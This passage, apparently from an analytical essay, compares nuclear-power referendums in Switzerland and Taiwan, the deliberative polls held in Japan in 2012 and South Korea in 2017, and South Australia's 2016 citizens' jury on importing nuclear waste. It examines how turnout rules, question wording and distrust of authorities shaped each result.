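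Switzerland will vote on the ban again on 28 February 2027, as Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027* reports. A popular initiative called "Stop the Blackout", supported by the People's Party, the centre-right Radical-Liberals and business figures, aims to allow new nuclear plants again. Parliament responded in June 2026 with a counter-proposal, an ordinary law that lifts the ban. The Greens, the Social Democrats and the Green Liberals opposed the law and needed 50,000 signatures to force a vote. They handed in more than 131,800, according to World Nuclear News' *Swiss citizens may get to vote on construction of new reactors* (2026).

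This time a Yes vote will support nuclear power, whereas in 2017 it opposed new plants. An online poll in September 2024 found 53% in favour of lifting the ban, a lead that a campaign could overturn. Opponents of lifting it argue that new plants would cost billions, make the country depend on foreign energy and hold back renewables. The business alliance in favour says that lifting the ban would not mean building a plant, because safety, financing and location would be considered only for a concrete project. That may well be true, but then voters will again be deciding about reactors that nobody has formally proposed, as they did in 1990 and 2017.

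### Taiwan: four votes in eight years

In Taiwan, positions on nuclear power follow party lines more closely. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), in government since 2016, has opposed nuclear power since the party was founded. The Kuomintang (KMT), which governed when the reactors were built, supports it. A referendum in Taiwan passes only if Yes beats No and at least a quarter of all eligible voters vote Yes.

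Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party wrote into law that every nuclear plant would close by 2025. In November 2018 voters repealed that clause by 5,895,560 votes to 4,014,215. On the same day they also voted to cut coal power and to keep a ban on food from the parts of Japan affected by Fukushima, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwanese vote to keep nuclear in energy mix*. Accepting reactors at home while refusing food from around a damaged reactor abroad need not be inconsistent, because Taiwan can easily do without the food, but the reactors supplied around 15% of its electricity.

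Taiwan's repeal changed the law but did not keep the plants open. In January 2019, two months after 59.5% of voters had rejected the closing date, the economics minister ruled out extensions and restarts, citing strong public objection.

The next vote, in December 2021, was on whether to open an unfinished plant at Lungmen, the island's fourth, where work had begun in 1999. Opening it lost by 4,262,451 votes to 3,804,755. Most people probably followed their party, so the result may not show that opinion on nuclear power had reversed within three years. Voters also decided on imports of pork containing a feed additive, the date of future referendums and the site of a gas terminal. *Voters say 'no' to all four referendum questions* (Su, Shih and colleagues) reports that the DPP recommended No on all four questions and the KMT Yes. The Yes share was 47.2% on the nuclear plant and between 48.4%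 and 49.0% on the others. Independent judgements of a reactor, a pork additive and a gas terminal would be unlikely to produce such similar numbers. Doubts about this particular plant can account for only a point or two of the result.

Turnout also fell, from 55% in 2018, when the vote coincided with local elections, to 41% in 2021, when it did not, according to the Taipei Times (2024). The DPP had separated referendums from elections in 2019, after long queues at the 2018 vote.

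### August 2025: three quarters in favour, and a failure

Taiwan's last reactor, the second unit at Maanshan in the south, shut down on 17 May 2025 when its licence expired. On 23 August voters voted on whether the plant should continue operating if the regulator confirmed that there were no safety concerns. Unusually, the question left the risk estimate to the regulator and asked voters only whether they wanted the plant on that condition.

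Taiwan's voters backed the proposal by 4,341,432 votes to 1,511,693, but it failed because the yes votes fell some 664,000 short of the required quarter of the electorate, about 5,005,000 people. World Nuclear News' *Taiwan's pro-nuclear vote fails to hit turnout threshold* reports that President Lai Ching-te called nuclear safety a scientific issue that "cannot be fully resolved in a single referendum". He was right that a referendum couldn't fully settle safety, but the ballot had left that question to the regulator.

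The campaign was short and drew little attention. Voters had just been through a large recall election for members of parliament, and online discussion only picked up in late July. Ho and Chen, both of the Taiwan FactCheck Center, report in *Analyzing the Narratives Behind Taiwan's Third Nuclear Power Plant Referendum* that the center found dozens of viral claims on social media, split about evenly between supporters and opponents of nuclear power.

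Opponents of nuclear power circulated a story that presented a 2001 blackout at the Maanshan plant as a near-catastrophe. The plant did lose power, but the reactor had been off for more than 21 hours, backup generators restored the supply, and no radiation escaped. At a televised forum, an opponent read out a letter from a young person in Fukushima, who wrote that more than 300 children there had developed thyroid cancer. That number is close to the official count of confirmed and suspected cases, but fact-checkers cite a review of 57 studies and of reports by the United Nations and the World Health Organization, which found no evidence that radiation had increased thyroid cancer there. Mass ultrasound screening finds many small tumours that would otherwise go unnoticed. Supporters of nuclear power responded by circulating a letter from another "Fukushima girl", with a picture that showed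 signs of being AI-generated.

Online posts about solar power were overwhelmingly hostile, more so than posts about nuclear power. After a typhoon damaged solar farms in July, posts about poisoned fish and toxic water spread widely, and a video of a bird collapsing after it drank near solar panels turned out to be AI-generated. These posts could affect the vote without mentioning reactors, since a voter who thinks solar power is poisonous has more reason to want the nuclear plant.

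Other disputes could not be settled by checking facts. Both sides cited the danger of war with China. Supporters feared a blockade of gas imports, and opponents feared an attack on a reactor. Experts disagreed about which costs to include when comparing electricity prices. The Center's work shows which claims were circulating, but not how many voters believed them or changed their vote.

Taiwan's government ruled out restarts after the nuclear side won the 2018 referendum, but it began preparing to restart the Maanshan plant after that side lost in 2025. Parliament had already allowed reactors to run for 60 years instead of 40 in May 2025, and the state power company Taipower applied for a new Maanshan licence in March 2026. The regulator completed its review of the restart plan in September, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026). Taipower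 still has to finish inspections of ageing parts, radiation and earthquake safety, and the economics minister has said that the plant could run again as soon as 2028.

### November 2026: the same issue on an election day

In November 2025 the KMT and its ally, the Taiwan People's Party, which together hold a majority in parliament, moved referendums back to election days, reversing the DPP's 2019 change. Voters had rejected the same move in 2021, as a DPP politician pointed out in Focus Taiwan's *Legislature approves return of referendums on national election days* (2025). The KMT and the DPP have therefore each changed a rule that largely determines turnout.

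On 28 November 2026 Taiwan voted on nuclear power alongside local elections. In the provisional count, 7,434,677 people, or 37% of the electorate, voted to end the "nuclear-free homeland" policy, and 4,557,768 voted against ending it. Joule Post's *Taiwan Nuclear Referendum 2026 Gives 7.43 Million Yes Votes* (2026) attributes the different outcome to turnout, which it puts at 62.79%.

No votes tripled in fifteen months, from 1.5 million to 4.6 million. A surge of opposition to nuclear power does not easily explain this, because Yes votes rose by 71% in the same period. Most of the 4.6 million presumably did not vote in 2025. The nuclear side won 59.5% and 62.0% in the two high-turnout votes, held eight years apart, and 47% and 74% in the low-turnout votes. The questions differed, so this does not prove that opinion stayed the same, but at least part of the apparent change came from changes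 in who voted.

The wording of the 2026 question favoured a Yes. Voters had to say whether they supported ending the policy by using nuclear power "to revitalise the economy", as translated in World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026). The Council of Europe advises against such leading wording, though its guidelines do not apply in Taiwan. Nobody tested a neutral version, so the size of the effect is unknown. The wording would have had to move about one voter in eight to overturn the 24-point lead.

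Taiwan's referendum drew little debate. Wei-hao Huang, a political scientist at National Sun Yat-sen University, told the Associated Press that he had barely seen the issue during the campaign, according to ABC News' *Taiwan votes to end 'nuclear-free homeland' policy* (2026). Huang thinks the KMT used it to get its own supporters to the polls. The referendum did not name a reactor or permit a restart. The cabinet said it would respect the result, but that a restart still required assured safety, a solution for nuclear waste and social consensus. It did not say how large a majority would count as consensus.

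### The same results under other countries' rules

The three countries have different quorums, so the same vote could have passed in one and failed in another. The next table applies each country's rule to votes that won a majority.

| Vote | Simple majority (Switzerland) | Yes from a quarter of electors (Taiwan) | Turnout above half (Italy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy 2011 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
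| Switzerland 1990, moratorium | Passes | Fails (about 22%) | Fails |
| Switzerland 2017, energy law | Passes | Fails (just under 25%) | Fails |
| Taiwan 2018 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Taiwan 2025 | Passes | Fails (21.7%) | Fails |
| Taiwan 2026 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Taiwan requires yes votes from a quarter of the electorate. Switzerland's ban on new reactors would have missed that threshold by a fraction of a percentage point, and Maanshan's supporters would have won easily under Swiss rules. But campaigns adapt to the rules, and Swiss parties would have worked harder to bring out voters if they had faced Taiwan's threshold.

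Opponents have a reason to stay at home under both quorums. In Italy, they can defeat a proposal by keeping turnout below the quorum. In Taiwan, a No vote never helps a proposal pass, but opponents who expect too few Yes votes to meet the quorum lose nothing by not voting. The No shares of 26% in Taiwan in August 2025 and 6% in Italy in 2011 are therefore both likely to understate opposition to the proposals, and neither is a good estimate of how many people accepted or rejected the risk.

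## Japan 2012 and South Korea 2017: two deliberative polls on nuclear power with different results

The Taiwanese and Italian results depended heavily on who turned out to vote. Turnout matters less in a deliberative poll because the organisers choose the participants, although those invited can decline. Japan held a deliberative poll on nuclear power in August 2012, and South Korea held one in October 2017. The Japanese participants moved towards giving up nuclear power, while the South Korean participants voted to finish two partly built reactors.

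### Japan: three options for 2030

On 29 June 2012, fifteen months after the accident at Fukushima, the Japanese government offered three options for nuclear power's share of electricity in 2030: zero, 15%, or 20–25%. The share had been 26% in 2010, according to The Japan Times. Three days later the government opened a "national debate" consisting of public hearings, written comments and a deliberative poll. James Fishkin described the poll as the first deliberative poll that any government had commissioned before a national decision (quoted in White, 2015, *Japan's 2012 National Debate on Energy and Environment Policy*).

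Yasunori Sone, a political scientist at Keio University, led the team that ran the poll. The team interviewed 6,849 voters by telephone in July, and 285 of those interested came to Tokyo on 4 and 5 August. They received briefing materials beforehand and filled in a questionnaire on arrival and again at the end. Participedia's *Deliberative Poll on Japan's Energy and Environmental Policy Options* (2012), an entry in an online collection of participation exercises, notes that the group had a higher share of men and people in work, and a lower share of housewives, than the telephone sample.

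Participants gave each option a score from 0 to 10. The organisers counted someone as a supporter of an option if that person gave it their highest score and the score was at least 6, according to Asahi Shimbun's *Support for nuke-free Japan rises to 47% after voter discussions*. The last row of the table shows people who did not clearly support any one option.

| Nuclear share in 2030 | By telephone, July | On arrival, 4 August | At the end, 5 August |
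|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 32.6% | 41.1% | 46.7% |
| 15% | 16.8% | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| 20–25% | 13.0% | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| No clear favourite | 37.6% | 27.7% | 24.9% |

Support for the zero option rose 14 points, and almost all of the net gain came from people who had no clear favourite at the start. Of that rise, 5.6 points, or about 16 people, came during the meeting. The average score for zero was 6.92 by telephone and 6.90 on arrival, and it rose to 7.31 only after the discussions. So the rise in support before the meeting did not come from greater enthusiasm for zero. Some participants may have come to like the other options less after reading the materials, or people may answer differently on paper than by telephone.

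Participants learned a little, with scores on a short quiz rising by 7.6% over the three surveys, according to Participedia. They also rated how much four considerations should count in choosing energy sources. Safety was rated highest throughout and rose from 8.88 to 9.27 out of 10. Sone concluded that many people still weren't convinced that nuclear plants were safe. But stability of supply, usually an argument for reactors, rose just as much, from 7.66 to 8.05. The rating for global warming fell from 7.10 to 6.80, and cost hardly moved. The greater weight on safety alone therefore doesn't explain the shift to zero. Support for energy saving by industry rose from 59.3% to 67%, so some participants may also have come to think that Japan could manage with less electricity.

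Few participants trusted the sources that could have told them how large the risk was. At the start, only 6.4% trusted information from the government, 3.6% trusted the electricity companies and 19% trusted nuclear specialists. By the end, trust in the specialists had risen by two points, while trust in charities and campaign groups had risen from 23% to 31.9%. *Nuclear Energy Policy and the National Deliberative Poll* (2014) describes this as a kind of "anomie", in which the public could find no reliable authority. Some participants complained that the experts' answers were vague or contradictory, particularly about disasters. Although 85.6% called the event very useful, only 34.7% thought the briefing materials treated different opinions equally.

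### The middle option and the change of government

E-shift, a network of anti-nuclear groups, suspected the government of designing the three options to lead people to the middle one, 15%, which the environment minister, Goshi Hosono, had said in May could be "one base". If so, the plan failed, since that option ended up with only 15.4% support. A better objection is that the option was ambiguous, because someone could choose 15% as a stage on the way to zero or as a permanent level. Japan's politicians later had to decide what these people had meant. A government panel counted many of them as supporters of a later phase-out and concluded that at least half of citizens wanted a society that did not depend on nuclear power.

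Supporters of nuclear power mainly criticized the haste, since the government had settled the form of the debate only days before it began. A Mainichi newspaper column, reposted in the Equality by Lot blog post *Japan’s energy future too important to be left to experimental polling method* (2012), objected to using an experimental method for such a decision at all. The public hearings also started badly when some speakers for the 20–25% option turned out to work for the nuclear industry.

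In September the governing Democratic Party proposed to do everything possible to end nuclear generation "in the 2030s", which people took to mean by 2039. White, who interviewed several of those involved, credits the proposal to the national debate and the weekly protests outside the prime minister's office, which drew 200,000 people at their peak by the organisers' count. An official who helped draft the strategy told White that the government would otherwise have chosen 15%. The poll's influence cannot be separated from that of the protests or the 89,124 written comments, almost 90% of which favoured a phase-out.

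The policy began to weaken almost immediately. Industry, the prefecture that stores Japan's spent fuel, and the American, British and French governments all objected to parts of it. On 19 September the cabinet promised only to take the strategy "into account". The Liberal Democratic Party won the general election in December and restarted the review from scratch, without submitting any of the documents from the national debate. Its energy plan of April 2014 called nuclear power "an important base-load power source". According to exit polls in December 2012, a majority of voters still wanted a phase-out. They had voted on other issues, so the reversal is not evidence that they had changed their minds.

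### South Korea: 471 people and two unfinished reactors

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in May 2017 after promising to cancel two reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6, near Busan. The reactors were by then 28.8% complete and had cost $1.4 billion. In June he announced that a public deliberation would decide whether to cancel them, and he promised to follow the result. Construction stopped for three months, which the owner expected to cost about 100 billion won ($88 million), according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*.

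The nine-member Public Deliberation Committee on Shin-Gori Nuclear Reactors No. 5 & 6 ran the process and described how it selected participants in its official report, *신고리 5·6호기 공론화 「시민참여형조사」 보고서* (2017). Interviewers surveyed 20,006 adults, sampled in proportion to region, sex and age, and 5,981 of them were willing to take part. The committee drew 500 of these people at random, so that the group matched the full sample in sex, age and opinion on the reactors. Of those selected, 478 attended the orientation on 16 September and 471 attended the final forum.

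Matching volunteers on their opinions is a sensible way to avoid a lopsided group, but it worked only for the opinion that the committee matched. On long-run policy, 45.6% of those chosen wanted to reduce nuclear power, compared with 39.2% of all 20,006 respondents. Most of the difference arose because fewer of those chosen answered "don't know" (7.5% against 16.8%). People with views on energy policy were presumably more willing to spend a weekend on it.

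The programme, which Participedia describes in detail, lasted 33 days, from 13 September to 15 October. Participants received a 70-page sourcebook by post. The committee wrote the chapters on the process and on nuclear power in general, and each camp wrote its own chapter of arguments. A random half of the copies had the camps' chapters in reverse order. Experts checked the numbers in the sourcebook but not the other claims. Participants then watched up to eleven online lectures and could put questions to experts from both sides. The three-day forum had four sessions, on the general arguments, safety and the environment, the economy, and the final decision. In each session, both camps gave presentations, groups of nine or ten talked for an hour, and each group put one question to each side.

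The committee surveyed participants four times, though it did not ask about the reactors at the orientation.

| | By telephone, Aug–Sept | Orientation, 16 Sept | Start of forum, 13 Oct | End of forum, 15 Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the reactors | 36.6% | not asked | 44.7% | 57.2% |
| Cancel them | 27.6% | not asked | 30.7% | 39.4% |
| Undecided | 35.8% | not asked | 24.6% | 3.3% |
| Reduce nuclear power in the long run | 45.6% | not asked | 45.9% | 53.2% |
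| Keep it at the same level | 32.8% | not asked | 37.2% | 35.5% |
| Expand it | 14.0% | not asked | 13.3% | 9.7% |
| Correct answers out of 8 | not asked | 2.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 |

The final question offered no "undecided" option. On it, 59.5% chose to finish the reactors and 40.5% chose to cancel them. The committee had announced beforehand that it would follow the majority if the gap was larger than the sampling error, which it put at plus or minus 3.6 points.

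The Korean pro-nuclear campaign group 원자력살리기국민연대 took the rising support as proof that accurate information mattered (*신고리 5,6호기 공론화위 권고안 대환영*, 2017), but the quiz results do not support this. Both camps knew about the same amount on the eve of the decision, and at the end those who wanted to cancel the reactors got 76.7% of the answers right, against 73.4% for those who wanted to finish them. The quiz covered facts such as the number of reactors in the country, the fuel they use and where most of the spent fuel is. None of the eight questions dealt with the probability or consequences of an accident, so the results are weak evidence of how well participants could estimate the risk.

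### Who changed their minds

Few participants switched sides. Between the telephone survey and the final question, 5.3% moved from cancelling the reactors to finishing them and 2.2% moved the other way, about 35 people in total. Most of the movement came from the undecided. Those who came to favour finishing the reactors made up 19.7% of all participants, and those who came to favour cancelling them made up 16.1%.

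The undecided nevertheless contributed less to the result than these figures suggest, because they split almost evenly. They added 3.6 points to the lead for finishing the reactors, while the few participants who changed sides added about 6, since each switch took a vote from one side and gave it to the other. Most of the undecided formed an opinion during the month of study, but support for construction among people with an opinion rose only from 57% in the telephone survey to 59.5% at the end.

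The total stayed stable, but opinion changed more within age groups. Among people with an opinion in the telephone survey, 85% of those over 60 wanted to finish the reactors, compared with 32% of those in their thirties. By the end the figures were 77.5% and 52.3%. The groups were small, with roughly 110 and 80 members, but their views had clearly moved closer together. At that point, only participants in their forties had a majority for cancelling.

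At the end, people who wanted to cancel the reactors rated the importance of safety at 6.8 out of 7, and those who wanted to finish them rated it at 6.6. The two groups differed far more on the importance of the cost of supplying electricity (5.4 against 6.4) and the stability of supply (5.9 against 6.6). Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019), in *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation*, likewise found that people who cared about stable supply and cost tended to choose construction, while those who cared most about safety and the environment tended to oppose it. Electricity bills and the effect on industry made no significant difference. Participants' importance ratings were much the same at the orientation as at the end, so they seem not to have made them up afterwards to justify their choice. The safety ratings measure how much participants cared about safety, not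 how large they thought the risk was.

Trust in the procedure may also have mattered. *The Effects and Antecedents of Perceived Fairness in the Deliberative Process* (2021), an analysis of the forum data, found that participants who thought the process was fair were more likely to change their opinion. The causation could run either way, since people who have just changed their minds have a reason to think well of the process that led them to do so.

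### The last speech before the vote

The order in which people hear arguments can influence them, for example through recency bias, the tendency to give more weight to whatever one heard last. Reversing the chapters in half of the sourcebooks makes such effects roughly cancel out across the group, though individual readers may still favour the chapter they read last. The organisers couldn't do the same with the speeches, because everyone in the hall heard them in the same order.

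Kim and Yim (2018), in *Compensation to Local Residents*, argue that one of these speeches influenced the results. They analysed participants' written answers to the final survey's questions about what the government should do if construction resumed and if it stopped. Participants mentioned local residents, companies and land 189 times, more often than electricity supply. Until the last day, the materials had mentioned the relocation and compensation of residents for only about five seconds, in one online lecture. Then, shortly before the final survey, a speaker for the opponents described people living near the Wolseong nuclear plant who had camped out for years to demand relocation. Kim and Yim attribute the answers to recency bias.

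The speech probably explains some of the answers, but not all. Of the 189 mentions, 119 came in reply to the question about what to do if construction stopped, and many of those asked for compensation for local firms and industry. A speech about the harm that plants do to their neighbours does not explain why people wanted to compensate a town for losing one. The survey also asked participants to think about what the losing side would need, which alone would bring residents to mind, and there was no comparison group that had not heard the speech. The speaker's side lost the vote on the reactors by 19 points, but the committee's recommendations to the government included the request for measures to protect and compensate residents, which 59 participants had written down.

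The two sides disputed the sourcebook before participants had read it. They had agreed to print objections as footnotes wherever they could not settle a point. The Korean Nuclear Society (2017), which supported construction, said that it had raised 19 objections to the opponents' chapter, and that the opponents accepted two, printed five as footnotes and left the other twelve passages unchanged. The society complained again after its side had won. In a joint statement, the Korea Atomic Industrial Forum and Korean Nuclear Society (2017) regretted "unverified" data and damage to fairness. The society had nothing to gain from complaining by then, which makes the complaint more credible, but this is still only one side's account.

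The pressure also came from outside. In Hankyoreh's *나는 신고리 5·6호기 공론조사 시민참여단입니다* (2017), a participant recalled seeing supporters of construction demonstrating near the venue and briefly worrying about revenge if the vote went against them.

### The money already spent

The most serious objection to the Korean poll is that the question favoured construction. Gil-soo Kim, a public administration scholar at Jeonbuk National University, concluded that the money already spent on the reactors and the public's familiarity with nuclear power partly forced the choice. According to the committee chairman's statement, *신고리 5·6호기 공론화위원회 위원장 발표문* (Ji-hyung Kim, 2017), the government wanted participants to weigh that spending along with safety, the progress of construction, compensation costs and the country's reserve generating capacity.

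Economists call money that can't be recovered a sunk cost, and consider it a mistake to let it influence a decision. But a partly built plant does give a legitimate reason to favor finishing, because less money remains to be spent. Suppose a reactor costs 100 to build and will be worth 80. It isn't worth starting, but once the builder has spent 29, finishing it costs only 71 and is worthwhile. If the reactor were worth only 60, finishing it to avoid wasting the 29 would be the sunk-cost mistake. Participants who reasoned in either way would have given the same answer in the Korean survey, so the result doesn't show how many made the mistake.

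Some critics also alleged the opposite bias. They thought the government's decision to stop work on the reactors before the deliberation began had put pressure on participants to cancel them.

The answers on long-run policy show how much depended on the partly built plant. Moon's government took a gradual phase-out for granted, and the committee added the question only after the nuclear industry argued during the process that the country should keep or expand nuclear power. Among participants who wanted to finish the reactors, 32.2% wanted to reduce nuclear power in the long run, compared with 84.0% of those who wanted to cancel them. About 19% of all participants were therefore in both majorities, wanting to finish these two reactors and then have less nuclear power. Swiss voters who rejected fixed closing dates and then accepted a ban on new plants made a similar choice. Isozaki (2018),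 in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the ‘Public Opinion’ in South Korea*, thinks that many of the initially undecided chose this practical solution, and that the Japanese media were wrong to report the vote as a rejection of the phase-out.

On 20 October the committee recommended finishing the reactors, reducing nuclear power, and tightening safety standards. Moon accepted two days later and ruled out any further reactors. In the final survey, 93.2% of participants had said they would respect a result they disagreed with. Kim and Bae suggest in *Comparative Analysis of Acceptance Factors for Public Deliberation* that the result was also easier to accept because it partly matched what the government wanted. The recommendation to reduce nuclear power did not last, and the country's current electricity plan includes two large new reactors. In a government survey from January 2026, 90% of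 respondents called nuclear power necessary and 70% wanted the new plants to go ahead, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry Releases Results of Nationwide Public Opinion Survey*.

### Why the two results differed

Matsui (2020), in *Nuclear Policy Decision Making and Deliberative Democracy*, finds the Japanese poll weaker than the Korean one because its participants were much less representative, the interested parties had no part in it, and the government was much less committed to the result. The second claim seems a little strong, because White lists campaigners among the experts at the Japanese poll, though in Korea both camps wrote the materials. The unrepresentative sample is unlikely to explain the Japanese support for zero nuclear power. The Japanese group had too many men, and in Korea 66.3% of men wanted to finish the reactors, compared with 52.7% of women. If Japanese men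 were also more supportive of nuclear power than women, a more balanced group would have supported zero even more strongly.

Much of the difference comes from the questions. The Japanese chose a target for 2030, eighteen years ahead, which required no sacrifice from anyone in 2012, while the Koreans decided about two reactors under construction. Korea's long-run question is closer to the Japanese one, and on these questions opinion in both countries moved away from nuclear power. But the options still differed. All three Japanese options were below the 2010 level, so people who wanted more nuclear power had no option. The Koreans could choose to reduce nuclear power, which is much easier to agree to than zero, but could not choose zero by a fixed date.

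Fukushima probably explains a good part of the remaining difference, mainly in participants' initial views. In the summer of 2012 the accident was recent and had happened at home, and only two of Japan's 50 reactors were running. Participants had therefore lived through several months in which the country managed almost without nuclear power, which made giving it up seem easier. For South Koreans in 2017, the accident was six years old and had happened in another country, although two earthquakes near South Korean plants had worried them. The accident does not explain why the Japanese participants shifted further during the poll. Among those with a clear favourite, support for zero nuclear power rose from 52% to 62%, whereas the Korean balance moved by less than three points.

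The information may account for that shift, but there is no way to check, because neither country gave some participants different materials to see whether they reached a different conclusion. Only a third of the Japanese participants thought their materials treated all opinions equally. The Korean format of one chapter for each camp, in alternating order, at least made it harder for the organisers to steer people, but it left disputed claims in print.

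Distrust fits the Japanese participants' initial views better than their later shift, because their trust in the government, the utilities and the specialists was low throughout. People who do not believe those who calculate the risk of an accident, or those who would have to deal with one, have good reason to want no reactors, whatever the official estimate. The Korean survey did not ask about trust in the same way, but 74 participants used the space for suggestions to call for an end to corruption in the nuclear industry and more openness in how it is run. Of these, 43 had voted to finish the reactors.

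## South Australia 2016: a citizens' jury on importing nuclear waste

In 2016 the government of South Australia asked a citizens' jury whether the state should store other countries' nuclear waste for payment. About two thirds of the jurors rejected the plan under any conditions. In their joint report, the jurors gave distrust of the government and the specialists as a reason. Participants in Japan's deliberative poll had also distrusted both, but they did not write a joint report.

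### The proposal and its forecast

South Australia already mined uranium, and in March 2015 its Labor government set up a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, into whether the state could do more business with the nuclear industry. Kevin Scarce, a retired rear admiral and former state governor, led it. The report of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle Royal Commission (2016) covers mining, fuel processing, nuclear power and waste. Jim Green, who edits the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor, thought the Commission was strongly biased towards the industry. Yet he acknowledges in *South Australian Citizens' Jury rejects nuclear waste dump plan* that the Commission found economic grounds to reject almost all the proposals it considered, with waste the main exception.

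Under the plan, South Australia would import 138,000 tonnes of used reactor fuel, which stays dangerously radioactive for many thousands of years, and 390,000 cubic metres of less radioactive waste. The state would take ownership of the waste when it arrived, store the fuel temporarily and later bury it deep underground. The Commission's consultants, Jacobs MCM, forecast revenue of A$257 billion and costs of A$145 billion over 120 years. Part of the income would go into a state wealth fund, an idea World Nuclear News' *Waste disposal offers opportunity to South Australia* reported when the Commission published its tentative findings.

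Most of the projected revenue comes from multiplying an assumed price of A$1.75 million per tonne of fuel by 138,000 tonnes, which gives about A$241 billion. The consultants based the price on what a country might spend on its own repository, less the cost of shipping the waste to Australia. For the tonnage, they assumed that South Australia would win half of the market open to it. Customers would pay on delivery from year 11, although the deep repository for fuel would not open until year 28. No country had agreed to the price, the tonnage or the payment terms.

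The Commission's two political conditions were broad social consent and the support of both main parties. Jay Weatherill, the Labor premier, used citizens' juries to find out whether there was broad social consent.

### Two juries and their questions

The newDemocracy Foundation, an Australian organisation that promotes citizens' juries, designed the process. Its research director later reviewed it in *Learnings from South Australia’s Nuclear Fuel Cycle Jury* (Carson, 2017), which lists many of the foundation's own mistakes.

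An agenda jury of 52 randomly selected people met over two weekends from late June 2016 to read the Commission's report and identify what the whole state should discuss. The jurors judged the waste facility the most important issue and grouped their concerns under safety, trust, community consent and economics. Officials then took these themes to 120 places across the state, including 31 Aboriginal communities, and counted more than 50,000 participants.

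The final jury met for six days over three weekends in October and November. Carson puts its size at 328, including some of the original 52, while most news reports say 350. Both figures are about ten times the average for a citizens' jury. The foundation wanted a large group partly because journalists often ask how a few dozen people can represent a population. It recruited jurors at random to match the state's demographic profile, but did not try to match the range of opinion on nuclear waste. A fifth of the jurors travelled from outside Adelaide.

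World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal* reports that the jury was asked "under what circumstances, if any," the state could pursue the "opportunity" to store and dispose of other countries' nuclear waste. The word "opportunity" favours the plan, and asking about circumstances encourages jurors to look for acceptable ones. The jury rejected the plan anyway, so the wording can't explain the result, though a neutral question might have produced a larger majority against it.

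Jurors heard more than 100 witnesses, including some they had voted to invite. On the fourth day they exchanged views in groups of seven, then moved to new tables and did so again. Small groups then wrote down the best arguments for and against, and the jurors sorted these into themes and turned them into a draft.

### What the jurors rejected

On 6 November the jury gave Weatherill a report of about 50 pages. Two thirds of its members did not want the state to store the waste "under any circumstances", while the rest would consider it under certain conditions. SBS's *Jury knocks back SA nuclear dump proposal* reports that 70% were opposed.

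The majority doubted that the government could build, run and regulate the site. They found that the promised billions rested on "assumptions with little support". They also raised safety concerns and pointed to the strong objections of Aboriginal communities. Britain had tested nuclear weapons on Aboriginal land in South Australia in the 1950s and 1960s. Many felt they had no right to make such a decision.

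Only the safety concern was mainly a risk estimate, and even that depended partly on who would run the site. In a statement to the Parliament of South Australia, *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Royal Commission* (2016), Weatherill said that the jury's economic objections centred on a lack of trust in the Commission's findings, in the modelling, and in the government's ability to deliver and operate the facility. He had some reason to prefer this reading, because a government can hope to win back trust, but he would have had little left to discuss if the jury had found the waste too dangerous. He also described the jury as opposed to the proposal "in its current form", which is milder than what two thirds of its members had said.

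Distrust can reasonably raise a risk estimate. Suppose engineers put the yearly chance of a serious leak at 1 in 100,000 if the operator follows the rules, and at 1 in 100 if it cuts corners. A juror who accepts both figures but sees a one-in-ten chance that the operator will cut corners should put the overall risk at about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the engineers' figure for a well-run site. Distrust of the forecast also lowers the expected benefit. Someone could therefore reject the plan while agreeing with the Commission about how dangerous the waste was.

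The consent of Aboriginal communities is a different matter, because a community's claim to refuse a repository on its land does not depend on the chance of a leak. The answer "under any circumstances" also suggests that many jurors were not judging the figures alone, since it ruled out the plan even with better figures or a better regulator. Either they did not believe that such improvements would come, or they objected on grounds that no estimate could change. The two-thirds vote was on the answer as a whole, so it doesn't show how many jurors held each reason.

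### Checking the forecast

Five days after the verdict, nuclear industry consultants gave a committee of the state parliament their assessment of the business case. The Nuclear Economics Consulting Group's *Review of Jacobs MCM Report Commercial Model* (2016) supports much of what the jurors had said about the figures.

The forecast's weakest point was its assumption that customers would pay A$1.945 million per tonne, including transport. Of the seven national cost estimates that Jacobs MCM had used, only the Swiss one was higher, and the Finnish and South Korean estimates were about a third of that price or less. The reviewers also found "little support or justification" for the 50% market share. Germany made up about 10% of the assumed market and was about to ban exports of its waste. The costs also looked optimistic because Jacobs MCM had based its 25% allowance for overruns on Australian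 non-nuclear projects, which usually have smaller overruns than nuclear ones.

| Change to the forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price falls from A$1.75 million to A$1 million per tonne | Gain of A$0.42 million per tonne | Loss of A$0.22 million per tonne |
| Costs rise by about 30% | Gain of A$0.42 million per tonne | Roughly zero |
| Fuel arrives, and customers pay, in year 28 instead of year 11 | Net present value of A$11.5 billion | Minus A$1.0 billion |
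| The less radioactive waste also waits for its repository, until year 24 | Net present value of A$11.5 billion | Minus A$1.8 billion |

The gains and losses per tonne are net of payments into the wealth fund. They are rough because the calculation assigns the cost of handling all the waste to the fuel alone.

Net present value is what a project's future income minus its future costs is worth today, with later sums counted for less. At the 10% yearly rate that the forecast mainly used, a dollar received in year 11 is worth about 35 cents today, and a dollar in year 28 about 7 cents. Discounting therefore shrinks a surplus of A$112 billion over 120 years to A$11.5 billion, and a 17-year delay eliminates it. The project would make money only if foreign governments paid decades before their waste had a permanent disposal site, and the reviewers doubted that customers would agree to this.

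Some of the errors understated the project's value. The forecast left out the jobs and taxes the project would bring, and the reviewers thought the 10% rate was conservative. They considered the study an acceptable starting point for more work, but not detailed enough to show that the project was commercially viable. Jacobs MCM had expected spending of about A$600 million in the first six years, before a final decision to invest. The reviewers recommended smaller steps, with a chance to stop at each, and early talks with possible customers.

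The jurors had therefore reached about the same judgment of the forecast as the specialists, without having seen their review. They had help finding the forecast's weak points. Richard Denniss, an economist at a think tank critical of the plan, had already mocked spending A$145 billion on the promise of later payment, as The Australia Institute's *SA Taxpayers asked to front $145 billion for nuclear dump gamble* reports. SBS's *Nuclear dump modelling biased* reports that two of the business case's six authors were the president and vice-president of an association that promotes international waste storage. Those links are a reason to check the numbers more closely, though they do not make them wrong.

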